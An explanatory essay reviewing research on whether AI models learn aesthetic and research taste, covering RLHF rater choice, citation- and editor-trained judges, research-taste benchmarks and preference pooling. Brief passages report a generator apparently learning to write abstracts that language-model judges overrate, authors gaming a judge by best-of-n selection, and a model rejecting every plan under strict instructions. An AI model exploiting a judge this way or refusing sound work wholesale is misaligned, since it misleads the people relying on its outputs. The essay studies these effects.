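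ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and ten poems are too few to show whether people or machines write better poetry, so the study is more useful as evidence about raters. Many of the people a developer can cheaply recruit to compare poems rarely read poetry, and they may prefer the poem that takes the least effort to read.

### Choosing raters for prose

RLHF would greatly enlarge the gap between the general readers and the trained writers in Chakrabarty's study. Suppose a model writes like the prompted chatbots half the time and like the human writers the other half. With β at 0.1, training on the general readers' choices about quality would raise the chatbot style to about 95% of the model's output, while training on the trained writers' choices would almost eliminate it. This supports half of Alexander's hypothesis by showing how untrained raters' mild liking for chatbot prose could make that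 prose nearly universal, but it doesn't show that this happened to R1.

A developer whose customers are mostly general readers can reasonably want to give them the prose they like, and the fine-tuned passages suggest that this may conflict little with pleasing trained writers. The trained writers liked those passages, and general readers preferred them to the prompted models' passages, which had pleased only the general readers. If that pattern holds for other kinds of writing, a developer can follow the trained writers' preferences with little loss of appeal to everyone else, but following general readers' preferences may produce prose that trained writers don't like at all.

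Trained writers cost more than general readers. The study paid writers $7.50 per quality comparison and general readers about $15 an hour. But trained writers agree more often, so a developer needs fewer of them to get a clear verdict on each pair. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised for a tutor in "Style, Taste & Aesthetics" who could immediately tell "cheap" prose from "expensive".

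Such expertise is narrow, however. The 28 writers all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old, and nearly all had trained in the same kind of programme. They may share a house style, which a reward model would learn along with their skill. After learning that they had preferred machine-written passages, many of the 21 writers interviewed also said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human work.

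## Can a model learn which research is worth doing?

Models can learn to predict which papers researchers will cite and which journals will publish them, sometimes better than experts can. They are also getting good at choosing experiments once a person has set the problem. The evidence that they can choose worthwhile problems themselves is much weaker.

Research is a useful test case because its results eventually become known. A researcher can have a model judge an old project's idea using only what people knew beforehand, then check its judgement against the outcome. But an outcome is only a rough sign of worth, since a mediocre idea in a fashionable field may attract far more citations than a careful negative result.

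### Four standards of research taste

| Standard | A model has taste if it can | What the standard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Predict which paper others will cite more | Good work that people overlook or notice late |
| Editors' decisions | Predict how prestigious a journal published the work | Ideas that never became published papers |
| Experts' preferences | Agree with experienced researchers | Good ideas that experts undervalue |
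| Progress per unit of computing | Reach a result with less experimentation | Whether the result was worth reaching |

Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences as the standard for Anthropic's TASTE benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* defines research taste more narrowly, for computational biology, as the chains of judgement calls that shape an analysis, such as when to revise an assumption.

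A model could meet one of these standards and fail another, just as a person who can guess next year's most-cited paper may still waste months of computing on badly designed experiments.

### Predicting citations

*TastyBench* measured a language model's research taste by the correlation between its ranking of papers and a ranking based on citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 about training algorithms. The citation ranking ordered these by how quickly they had gathered citations in their first 15 months. For the other ranking, the model compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and its choices were converted into an Elo ranking.

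The result was negative, and one version of the post is titled *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. But with 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.3 is difficult to distinguish from zero, so the test could have detected only a fairly strong ability. The papers were also similar in topic and had all done reasonably well, which makes them hard for anyone to rank.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the task on far more data. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measure a paper's impact by its expected total citations. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They matched the papers in each pair by field and date, because citation rates differ between fields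 and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

Their model, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. During training, it writes several answers for each pair and receives a reward for each correct one. The reward can be verified because citations stand in for taste.

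In one example, the judge compared two papers published a week apart in July 2025, one on a training algorithm and the other on generating varied practice data. It correctly picked the algorithm, and its explanation was that such methods stay useful longer than data pipelines. An experienced researcher might give the same reason, but the question was about citation counts, not which project deserved the effort.

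#### How well the judge did

Tong and colleagues tested every pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guesses at random therefore scores about 25%, one that always picks the first paper scores zero, and one that knows nothing about research but picks the same paper both times scores about 50%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to pick the same paper in both orders.

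The largest Qwen3 model they trained, with 30 billion parameters, started well above that:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without any of this training. A difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small open model can catch up with a leading general one, but not much evidence that citation training gives a model an ability the leading models lack.

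A judge might succeed by recognising the work of famous laboratories, even without seeing the authors' names. To test this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter. They also collected 245 pairs on closely matched topics. On these pairs, the two Qwen3 judges still gained 8.3 to 11.8 points from training. The gains also held on papers published after the original models were released, which those models could not have memorised.

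These controls make it unlikely that fame or memory fully explains the judge's success, but they don't rule out fashion. A popular method or a confidently written abstract could raise a paper's citations, review scores and online attention. The papers from 2025 have had little time to gather citations, so the judge's success with them is weak evidence about long-term impact, which is part of Tong and colleagues' definition.

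### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. It receives the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposes a follow-up, which it writes up as a new title and abstract. Scoring a single idea is hard, so the generator writes a group of ideas for each paper and the judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin chess tournament. An idea's reward is its win rate:

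reward = wins / (*G* − 1)

Here *G* is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the others earns 0.75. The reward depends only on how an idea compares with the others in its group, so the best of five dull ideas is still rewarded, and training makes ideas like it more common.

After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two generators beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the same months as the training papers, and in 83.0% on later papers. On the same-month papers, it also won 61% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43% with Gemini 3 Pro.

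All these verdicts came from three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which voted on which idea had more potential, even when one of them had generated one of the ideas. Tong and colleagues list among the study's limitations that nobody carried out any of the proposals, so whether the winning ideas would have worked is unknown.

Most of the improvement came from rewarding whatever an ordinary language model rates as promising, rather than from the citation training. When the researchers took the rewards from the same small model before its citation training, the resulting generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% of the time on later papers (50% would mean no improvement). The evaluators were language models too, so Scientific Thinker may largely have learned to write abstracts that such models rate highly.

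### Learning from editors' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a training signal because citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on authors' networks and a journal's prestige, and aren't available when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. The researchers used editors' decisions instead. They reduced each published article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. A model then had to predict which of four journal tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published the article.

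They fine-tuned models on between about 2,100 and 5,600 labelled pitches in each of eight fields, at a cost of about $10 per field for one of the models. In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the same 120 test pitches:

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
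| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The best results in the other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. The fine-tuned management models had learned from 4,479 examples in exactly the format of the test, while the experts had only their general experience. The correct answers were based on decisions about complete papers, and a good question may end up in a minor journal because the study was poorly done. The experts' majority vote was also based on few ratings, an average of 3.2 per pitch, and 31 pitches ended in a tie.

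The experts barely agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. When the researchers gave credit for near misses, the score rose to 0.307. The experts apparently shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

The leading models seem to have had the same trouble. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The models that looked almost useless at naming tiers were therefore fairly good at ranking pitches, much as the experts on Chinese painting agreed more when comparing works than when rating them.

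#### What the fine-tuned models learned

Gong and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues. Otherwise, they reason, the models would have done better than chance before fine-tuning, since their training data probably covered journal prestige. This argument is weak because a model still has to learn which cues go with which tier, and fine-tuning may have taught it that.

A better test cut each pitch down to a brief statement of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied heavily on the pitches' wording. What the larger model had learned depended less on wording, and could be a sense of which questions are good or simply knowledge of the topics that top journals tend to publish.

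The two projects also got different results from reasoning. A model trained to reason before naming the tier scored 40.3% in management, well below plain fine-tuning, and Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words. Scientific Judge reasons at length and still improved a great deal, but its task was to choose between two papers, which may be easier to reason about than the boundary between "strong" and "fair".

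### Can models turn down a bad plan?

Picking the better of two ideas doesn't help much if neither is worth months of work. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject research plans whose experiments could not properly test their hypotheses. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 on which the reviewers were confident and largely agreed about soundness. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

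On average, 12 models approved 74.0% of the plans that reviewers had considered unsound. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, that rate fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound plans also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every plan.

On average, the stricter instructions made the models less likely to judge a plan sound, but no more accurate. With sound and unsound plans weighted equally, the models were right 58.9% of the time with the ordinary instructions and 58.2% with the strict ones, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Several models improved, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 58.9% to 68.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 62.7% to 69.3%), but large losses by other models cancelled these gains. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary instructions, fell from 69.6% to 50%.

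Some of the models' apparent errors may come from the reviewers' ratings, because the reviewers had read complete papers and may have marked plans down for problems in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each plan, and researchers often disagree about proposals.

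### Does research taste double every three months?

In October 2026 P-Zero Research reported that models' experimental research taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of experts. The claim comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours, to reach the same score

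A GPU is the kind of chip that trains AI models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it would need about 17 GPU hours to match what the best expert achieved with 40.

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't train on them. They published one task that they had not used. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, trying to make a small model trained on the selection predict new text as well as possible.

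The model under test only describes experiments, which separates its taste from its programming skill. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carries them out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next until it has used 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, and their best attempt at each task became the baseline. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

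The lead over the experts is real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1's multiplier was about 1.7, but its interval included 1 (no advantage).

The three-month figure depends on measuring speed. The models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. Both trends can be correct, because experiments usually bring smaller gains as a project goes on. If an expert spent the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better model could pass the expert's final score in half the time, which would count as a doubling of taste.

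#### Is this taste or optimisation?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that the benchmark measures how well models optimise a metric. Much of the design supports his objection. In most research, deciding what to measure is part of the work, but here somebody else chose each problem, and the model sees a score after every submission, calculated on data very similar to the final test.

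Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by hiding it from the models on four tasks, along with the details of how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the models might compare better if the experts couldn't see it either.

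The models didn't invent anything fundamentally new, either. Claude Fable 5 examined 540 of their final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found no component that was new to the literature. But the experts' submissions also had none. Most combined known methods, so the tasks may reward skilful combination.

Optimising a metric with a limited number of experiments does take judgement. A researcher has to decide which experiment to run, when to abandon it and whether an improvement is just noise. The strongest experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at recognising noise. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

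TasteVal therefore measures only part of research taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn say. Their test leaves out picking interesting problems, which their definition includes. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe the finding more broadly, as being about "AI's ability to self-direct research", although no model in TasteVal chose its own direction. Baig and colleagues, discussing their own benchmark, distinguish taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. TasteVal almost entirely tests taste in research that is easy to verify.

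### Choosing the next step and the question

Anthropic has compared models with its own researchers on a smaller scale, using single decisions from real work. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

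Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, released about five months later, 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that the comparison isn't like-for-like because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At win rates of 64% and 20%, the researchers would win more often overall if strong moves made up more than about a third of their decisions.

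Hindsight affects both results. The judge knew what had followed from the researcher's step but had to imagine what would have followed from the model's, which nobody had tried. This knowledge counts against the researcher when the step led to a detour and in the researcher's favor when it worked. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge.

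Choosing a whole research question may be harder. Hall and Myers tested models in political economy and found that the newest ones designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat different weakness in models' research proposals. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Their proposals matched the ideas in the new papers at only 18% of the human level.

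Zhong and colleagues report that experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no later paper, and that the models' work fell furthest behind in its expected chance of success. These ratings suggest that the unmatched proposals were not good ideas the whole field had overlooked.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if a research direction is much less specific than a research question. A model can learn from recent papers that many people work on a topic, but it can't infer from that which question about the topic has an interesting answer that researchers could find. Models may have done better at study design in political economy because the field has a fairly standard set of designs to choose from.

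### If the predictions start to steer research

So far, these judges have mostly predicted the choices of people who weren't consulting them. That would change if researchers used a citation-trained judge to choose their projects, or if AI tools used one to recommend papers to cite.

Suppose two papers are equally good. Half of the researchers who might cite them choose for themselves and split evenly, and the other half cite whichever paper the judge ranks higher. The higher-ranked paper gets 75% of the citations. The pair then enters the next training set as a clear win for that paper, and the judge seems to have been right. The judge's measured accuracy could keep rising this way without its taste improving.

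Authors could also tailor their abstracts to the judge. Scientific Judge takes only titles and abstracts as input, so an author could generate twenty abstracts for the same experiment and publish the one the model predicts will be best received. This is best-of-*n* sampling, and it would tend to select abstracts that the judge overrates.

The effect on ideas could be more serious. Scientific Thinker starts from papers that are already highly cited, so if many laboratories used it, they would probably receive similar follow-up ideas for the same papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A judge trained on early citations would rank these papers low, and if people followed its rankings, fewer would read the papers and discover their value.

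Training on editors' decisions carries a similar risk. Gong and colleagues suggest using their models to sort the pitches they are most confident about and sending the uncertain ones to people. This seems reasonable, since accuracy on the most confident tenth of predictions averaged 94.6%. But the model would then choose some of what journals published, and the next model would learn those choices as if editors had made them.

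Developers couldn't avoid this by relying on older records, because standards change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of recent pitches in the right tier, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles. Developers could exempt a random share of papers from the judge's assessment and use only those for training and testing, but this would be hard to enforce once the tools were in general use. They could also rely more on outcomes that attention can't produce, such as whether another laboratory can reproduce a result.

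## Whose taste does a model learn, and can it learn one person's?

A model trained on pooled judgements can learn a taste that hardly any of the raters have. A model can also learn something about one person's taste. But in two recent experiments with real researchers, a model fitted to one person predicted their choices only a little better than the best alternative trained without their data.

### How much taste do people share?

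Two people can disagree about a face because their tastes differ or because one of them answered carelessly. To separate these causes, Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart. If a rater scored a face higher than other people did on both occasions, he counted the difference as private taste. If it appeared only once, he counted it as noise. He measured shared taste by how much the average ratings varied from face to face, then calculated:

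private share = private variation / (private variation + shared variation)

In the first experiment, 31 people rated 77 faces from 1 to 7, and the private share was 0.49. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 across three experiments. These figures exclude the tendency of some people to give lower ratings to everything. If those people actually like the faces less, the range becomes 0.57 to 0.65.

Hönekopp points out that average ratings become reliable with enough raters, even when the raters barely agree. If the ratings of 80 people correlate at only 0.10 with one another, their averages still have a reliability of 0.90. Many researchers had taken such reliable averages as evidence that people largely agree about faces. A reward model fitted to thousands of raters can likewise learn a stable taste when the raters have little taste in common.

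The private share also depends on what people are comparing. It averaged 0.84 among faces of middling attractiveness and 0.35 among the most and least attractive faces. The amount of private variation hardly changed, but the middling faces had much less shared variation. Something similar probably happens as image generators improve, because once obvious mistakes are rare, more of the remaining disagreement is private.

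#### Faces, landscapes and art

People agree much less about art than about faces. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of picture in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. In *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, Chamberlain (2022) puts the agreement at 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These percentages describe how closely people's preferences track one another, not how often two people would choose the same picture, so 8% means very little shared taste.

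*Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports that the order was the same whether people rated a picture or pressed keys rapidly to keep it on the screen. When agreement is near zero, knowing that an artwork is one person's favourite barely helps predict where another person would rank it, so the institute goes too far when it adds that one person's favourite was likely to be another's least favourite.

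Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because those judgements matter in everyday life, while judgements of art depend more on individual experience. If so, AI developers are working in the harder area, since posters, web pages and poems are human artefacts.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied Hönekopp's method to abstract paintings. Ninety-five women who were not art experts rated 100 paintings and 100 men's faces. Private taste accounted for about 75% of the stable variation for paintings and 40% for faces. Half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as they thought other people would. For paintings, this lowered the private share only from 74% to 68%. A developer who tells raters to judge on behalf of the average user may therefore still collect a lot of private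 taste, because raters also disagree about what other people like.

The correlations in this experiment give a rough idea of how much a model could gain from personalisation. If ratings follow bell curves, a perfect model of average taste would predict which of two abstract paintings a person prefers about 65% of the time. A perfect model of that person's own taste would be right a little over 80% of the time, with the remaining errors coming from the person's inconsistency. For faces, the figures are about 75% and 85%, so personalisation could improve predictions less.

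### What averaging does to divided tastes

Krea's objection to mixing people's tastes can be put into numbers. Suppose a developer collects choices among three posters. Poster A is sparse, B is crowded and colourful, and M is somewhere in the middle. The raters have these preferences:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | M | B |
| 40% | B | M | A |
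| 10% | M | A | B |
| 10% | M | B | A |

M beats A in 60% of comparisons because the people who prefer B also prefer M to A. It beats B 60% of the time for the same reason, and A and B tie. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores M 0.405 higher than A and B, the same gap as between the two kinds of goldfish poem. If the original model produced all three equally often, training with β at 0.1 multiplies M's odds against each of the others by 58. M's share rises from a third to 58/(58 + 1 + 1), or about 97%, although 80% of the raters would have preferred A or B.

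Whether this is a bad result depends on how much people like their second choice. Suppose everyone gives their first choice 10 points and their last choice 0. If the second choice is worth 9, M averages 9.2 points and A and B average 4.9, so M is an excellent compromise. If the second choice is worth 1, M averages 2.8 and A and B average 4.1. People make the same comparisons either way, so the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. A designer who showed all three posters would give everyone their first choice.

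#### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater was or what the rater thought the instructions meant. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is an output's average chance of winning against the alternatives:

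Borda count of A = average of P(A beats B) over all alternatives B

In the poster example, M's Borda count is 60% and each of the others' is 45%, leaving out comparisons of a poster with itself. The Borda count is named after a voting system in which each voter gives the most points to their first choice and fewer to each later choice. The points and the percentages produce the same ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real datasets satisfy none of these conditions exactly, so the result is a guide to what pooling tends to do.

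The Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three posters X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Most raters prefer X to Y, but Y always beats Z, so Y's count is 70%, compared with 60% for X. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would produce Y about 95% of the time. If the developer had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have won. Mediocre outputs in a dataset can therefore affect which of the good outputs a model learns to produce.

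Raters can also gain by lying. If everyone who preferred X claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 40% and X would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, since few care what the finished model produces. But users might lie when voting on a tool they rely on, and illustrators might lie to help their own style prevail.

The Borda count also gives little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Training on their pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This effect isn't always harmful, because a method that gave full weight to strong feelings would let the people with the most extreme views dominate. But the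 developer can't correct for it afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone.

### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can predict a range of opinions instead of a single score. In one version of distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each output gets an average score μ and a spread σ:

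P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve. Two posters can have the same average but different spreads. The spread is large if people either love or hate the poster and small if everyone finds it acceptable.

The researchers tested the method on a mixture of two kinds of judgement. Some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless, but the reward model had no information about which question each rater had answered. When the researchers trained it on either kind alone, the answers accounted for 77% to 89% of the estimated variation in scores. In the mixture, this fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that the model was missing information.

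They then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. With ordinary training, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Another version of their method, combined with this cautious rule, cut that to 13% and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. The same caution would be a mistake for art, because it would penalise every picture that some viewers dislike and favour safe compromises such as poster M. A gallery looking for memorable pictures would do better to use a score near the top of the range.

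When the data is anonymous, distributions also can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are just unsure. In the example with A, B and M, the pooled percentages would be the same if all the raters had the same taste, slightly favoured M and were often unsure. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to record who made each choice, and preferably ask some people the same question twice, as Hönekopp did.

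#### Separate models for groups

With that record, a developer could train one reward model for people who like sparse posters and another for people who like crowded ones. Separate models make sense where groups clearly differ, as the trained writers and general readers did when they judged chatbot prose.

Demographic groups are less promising. In Hönekopp's second experiment, Asian, Black and white raters judged Asian, Black and white faces. They rated faces of their own race 3.5 on average and other faces 3.3, a small difference on a seven-point scale. The private share was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, where all the faces and raters were white.

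Even a shared upbringing leaves much of taste unexplained. Medical News Today describes research on faces led by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer, who tested more than 35,000 people online and estimated that any two people agree about half the time. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that their study of twins traced the disagreements mostly to experiences unique to each person, and that even identical twins differed. A developer who wants groups with similar tastes should probably form them from people's choices rather than from age, sex or nationality.

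### Learning from one person's choices

The most direct way to learn one person's taste is to collect enough of that person's choices. The LessWrong post *this week in fashion* describes an attempt to do this for one woman. Her partner, who wrote the post, cut pictures of outfits out of Vogue's archive and persuaded her to make about 1,000 comparisons. He turned the pictures into CLIP embeddings, trained a reward model on her choices and ranked the whole archive. She thought the top 15 outfits captured her taste pretty well. That is encouraging, but the best 15 outfits from a collection that size might please many people. A better test would have been to mix in another person's top 15 and ask her to pick out her own.

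Few people will make 1,000 comparisons, and her enthusiasm faded when he asked for 20,000 more. Newer methods therefore learn from many people first and use the individual's choices only to work out how that person differs. Variational preference learning (2024) turns a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers that represents the user's taste, then gives the list to the reward model along with the output. LoRe (2025) learns a small set of basic scores that all users share and gives each user their own weights:

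*r*user(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Suppose one basic score rises with empty space and another with bright colour. A few choices from a new user may be enough to estimate how much each matters to them, because the model has already learned to recognise both. But if nobody in the original group cared about hand lettering, no weighting of the basic scores will capture a new user's love of it.

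Image generators are well suited to personalisation because users can compare two pictures in seconds. Midjourney lets its users rank pairs of pictures and then steers its output towards their choices. Researchers have also fitted separate reward models to individual Pick-a-Pic users.

However, one person's choices may not fit a single ranking. A reader who tried the fashion website began by looking for office wear, got bored and switched to party clothes, then drifted back to office wear. She expected her choices to form a loop. The post's author replied that the reward model would average out occasional inconsistencies and give every outfit in a consistent loop the same score. But this discards her observation that she wanted different things for different occasions. She suggested labelling each choice with its purpose.

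### Seven quantum researchers

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to learn a researcher's taste from very few choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for fitting and another 10 for testing.

A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A population model then gives each criterion a weight and adds general rules. To fit the population model to one researcher, the method adjusts the weights and adds personal rules, which it keeps only if they correct at least one mistake in predicting the researcher's 15 choices without causing new ones. Two researchers can accept the same scores and still choose differently if one cares more about novelty and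 the other about generality.

The shared parts of the system were also trained using hindsight. A teacher model could look at citations and later papers, find where the scoring had gone wrong and rewrite the instructions. The finished system has access only to information that was available when a proposal was written.

A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two proposals swapped places, and the researchers' confident choices counted for more:

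| Method | Score on the researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| LoRe | 0.595 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.629 |
| Population model, no personal choices | 0.680 |
| Population model with adjusted weights | 0.679 |
| Full method | 0.693 |

The full method beat all the other approaches to personalisation, but so did the population model, which had no information about the individual. Personal fitting added 0.013, or about one more correct answer on a test of only 70 choices. GPT-5.5's low score may understate what it learned, because a prompted model can lose points by changing its answer when the options are reordered, while the population model's formula gives the same answer in either order.

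The choice of population model mattered more. The final score fell to 0.644 when Fan and colleagues replaced theirs with Scientific Judge, the model that Tong and colleagues had trained on citations, and to 0.583 when they used a general-purpose judge. Despite its name, their own population model is closer to the shared opinion of three AI models than to a survey of physicists. Its training labels came from a vote of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had access to the hindsight evidence.

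Personal fitting did help in some cases. When the method ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal choices to 0.613 with all 15, although it fluctuated as choices were added. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. A population model gives everyone the same answer, so it can't be right about both people on any of those five. The full method was right about both on three. It raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher and lowered it from seven to six for the other. The paper presents these two researchers as an illustration, so their results show what fitting can do but not how often it succeeds.

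In a separate trial, 20 researchers explored proposals ranked by the full method and by a prompted language model. In 68% of the cases where the rankings differed and the researcher engaged more with one method's suggestion, that suggestion came from the full method. The trial didn't test the population model alone, so it can't show how much of this success was due to learning the individual's taste.

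### TIGER: generating ideas for one researcher

Fan's system ranks existing proposals, whereas *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) trains models to write ideas for a particular researcher. Five language models generated 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real requests for research ideas. Five "researchers" then rated every idea, but only two were people, both PhD students. The others were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

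For each of the five, the team trained a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters, then used its scores to train a generator with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote the idea in plain language so that persuasive wording couldn't raise its score. A quality judge subtracted points if the idea misrepresented or repeated earlier work, or proposed a study that nobody could carry out.

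The two students' tastes turned out to be hard to tell apart. The table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the order the student did:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy for PhD student 1 | Accuracy for PhD student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own ratings | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other student's ratings | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings | 54.4% | 45.8% |

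Each student's own reward model was better than the other student's by only 1.9 and 5.3 points, even though each student had supplied 2,000 ratings. Gu and colleagues also used these same test requests to choose the final version of each reward model, which gives a student's own model a small advantage. The gap between the students and the language models was larger, though part of it may come from the input, since the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review. Still, a reward model trained on Haiku's ratings instead of the students' would have learned a noticeably different taste.

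The personal generators did fairly well against GPT-4.1, a much older model. In blind comparisons, one student preferred the personal generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other student did in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten, so neither result is strong evidence. The three language models chose their own generators' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons.

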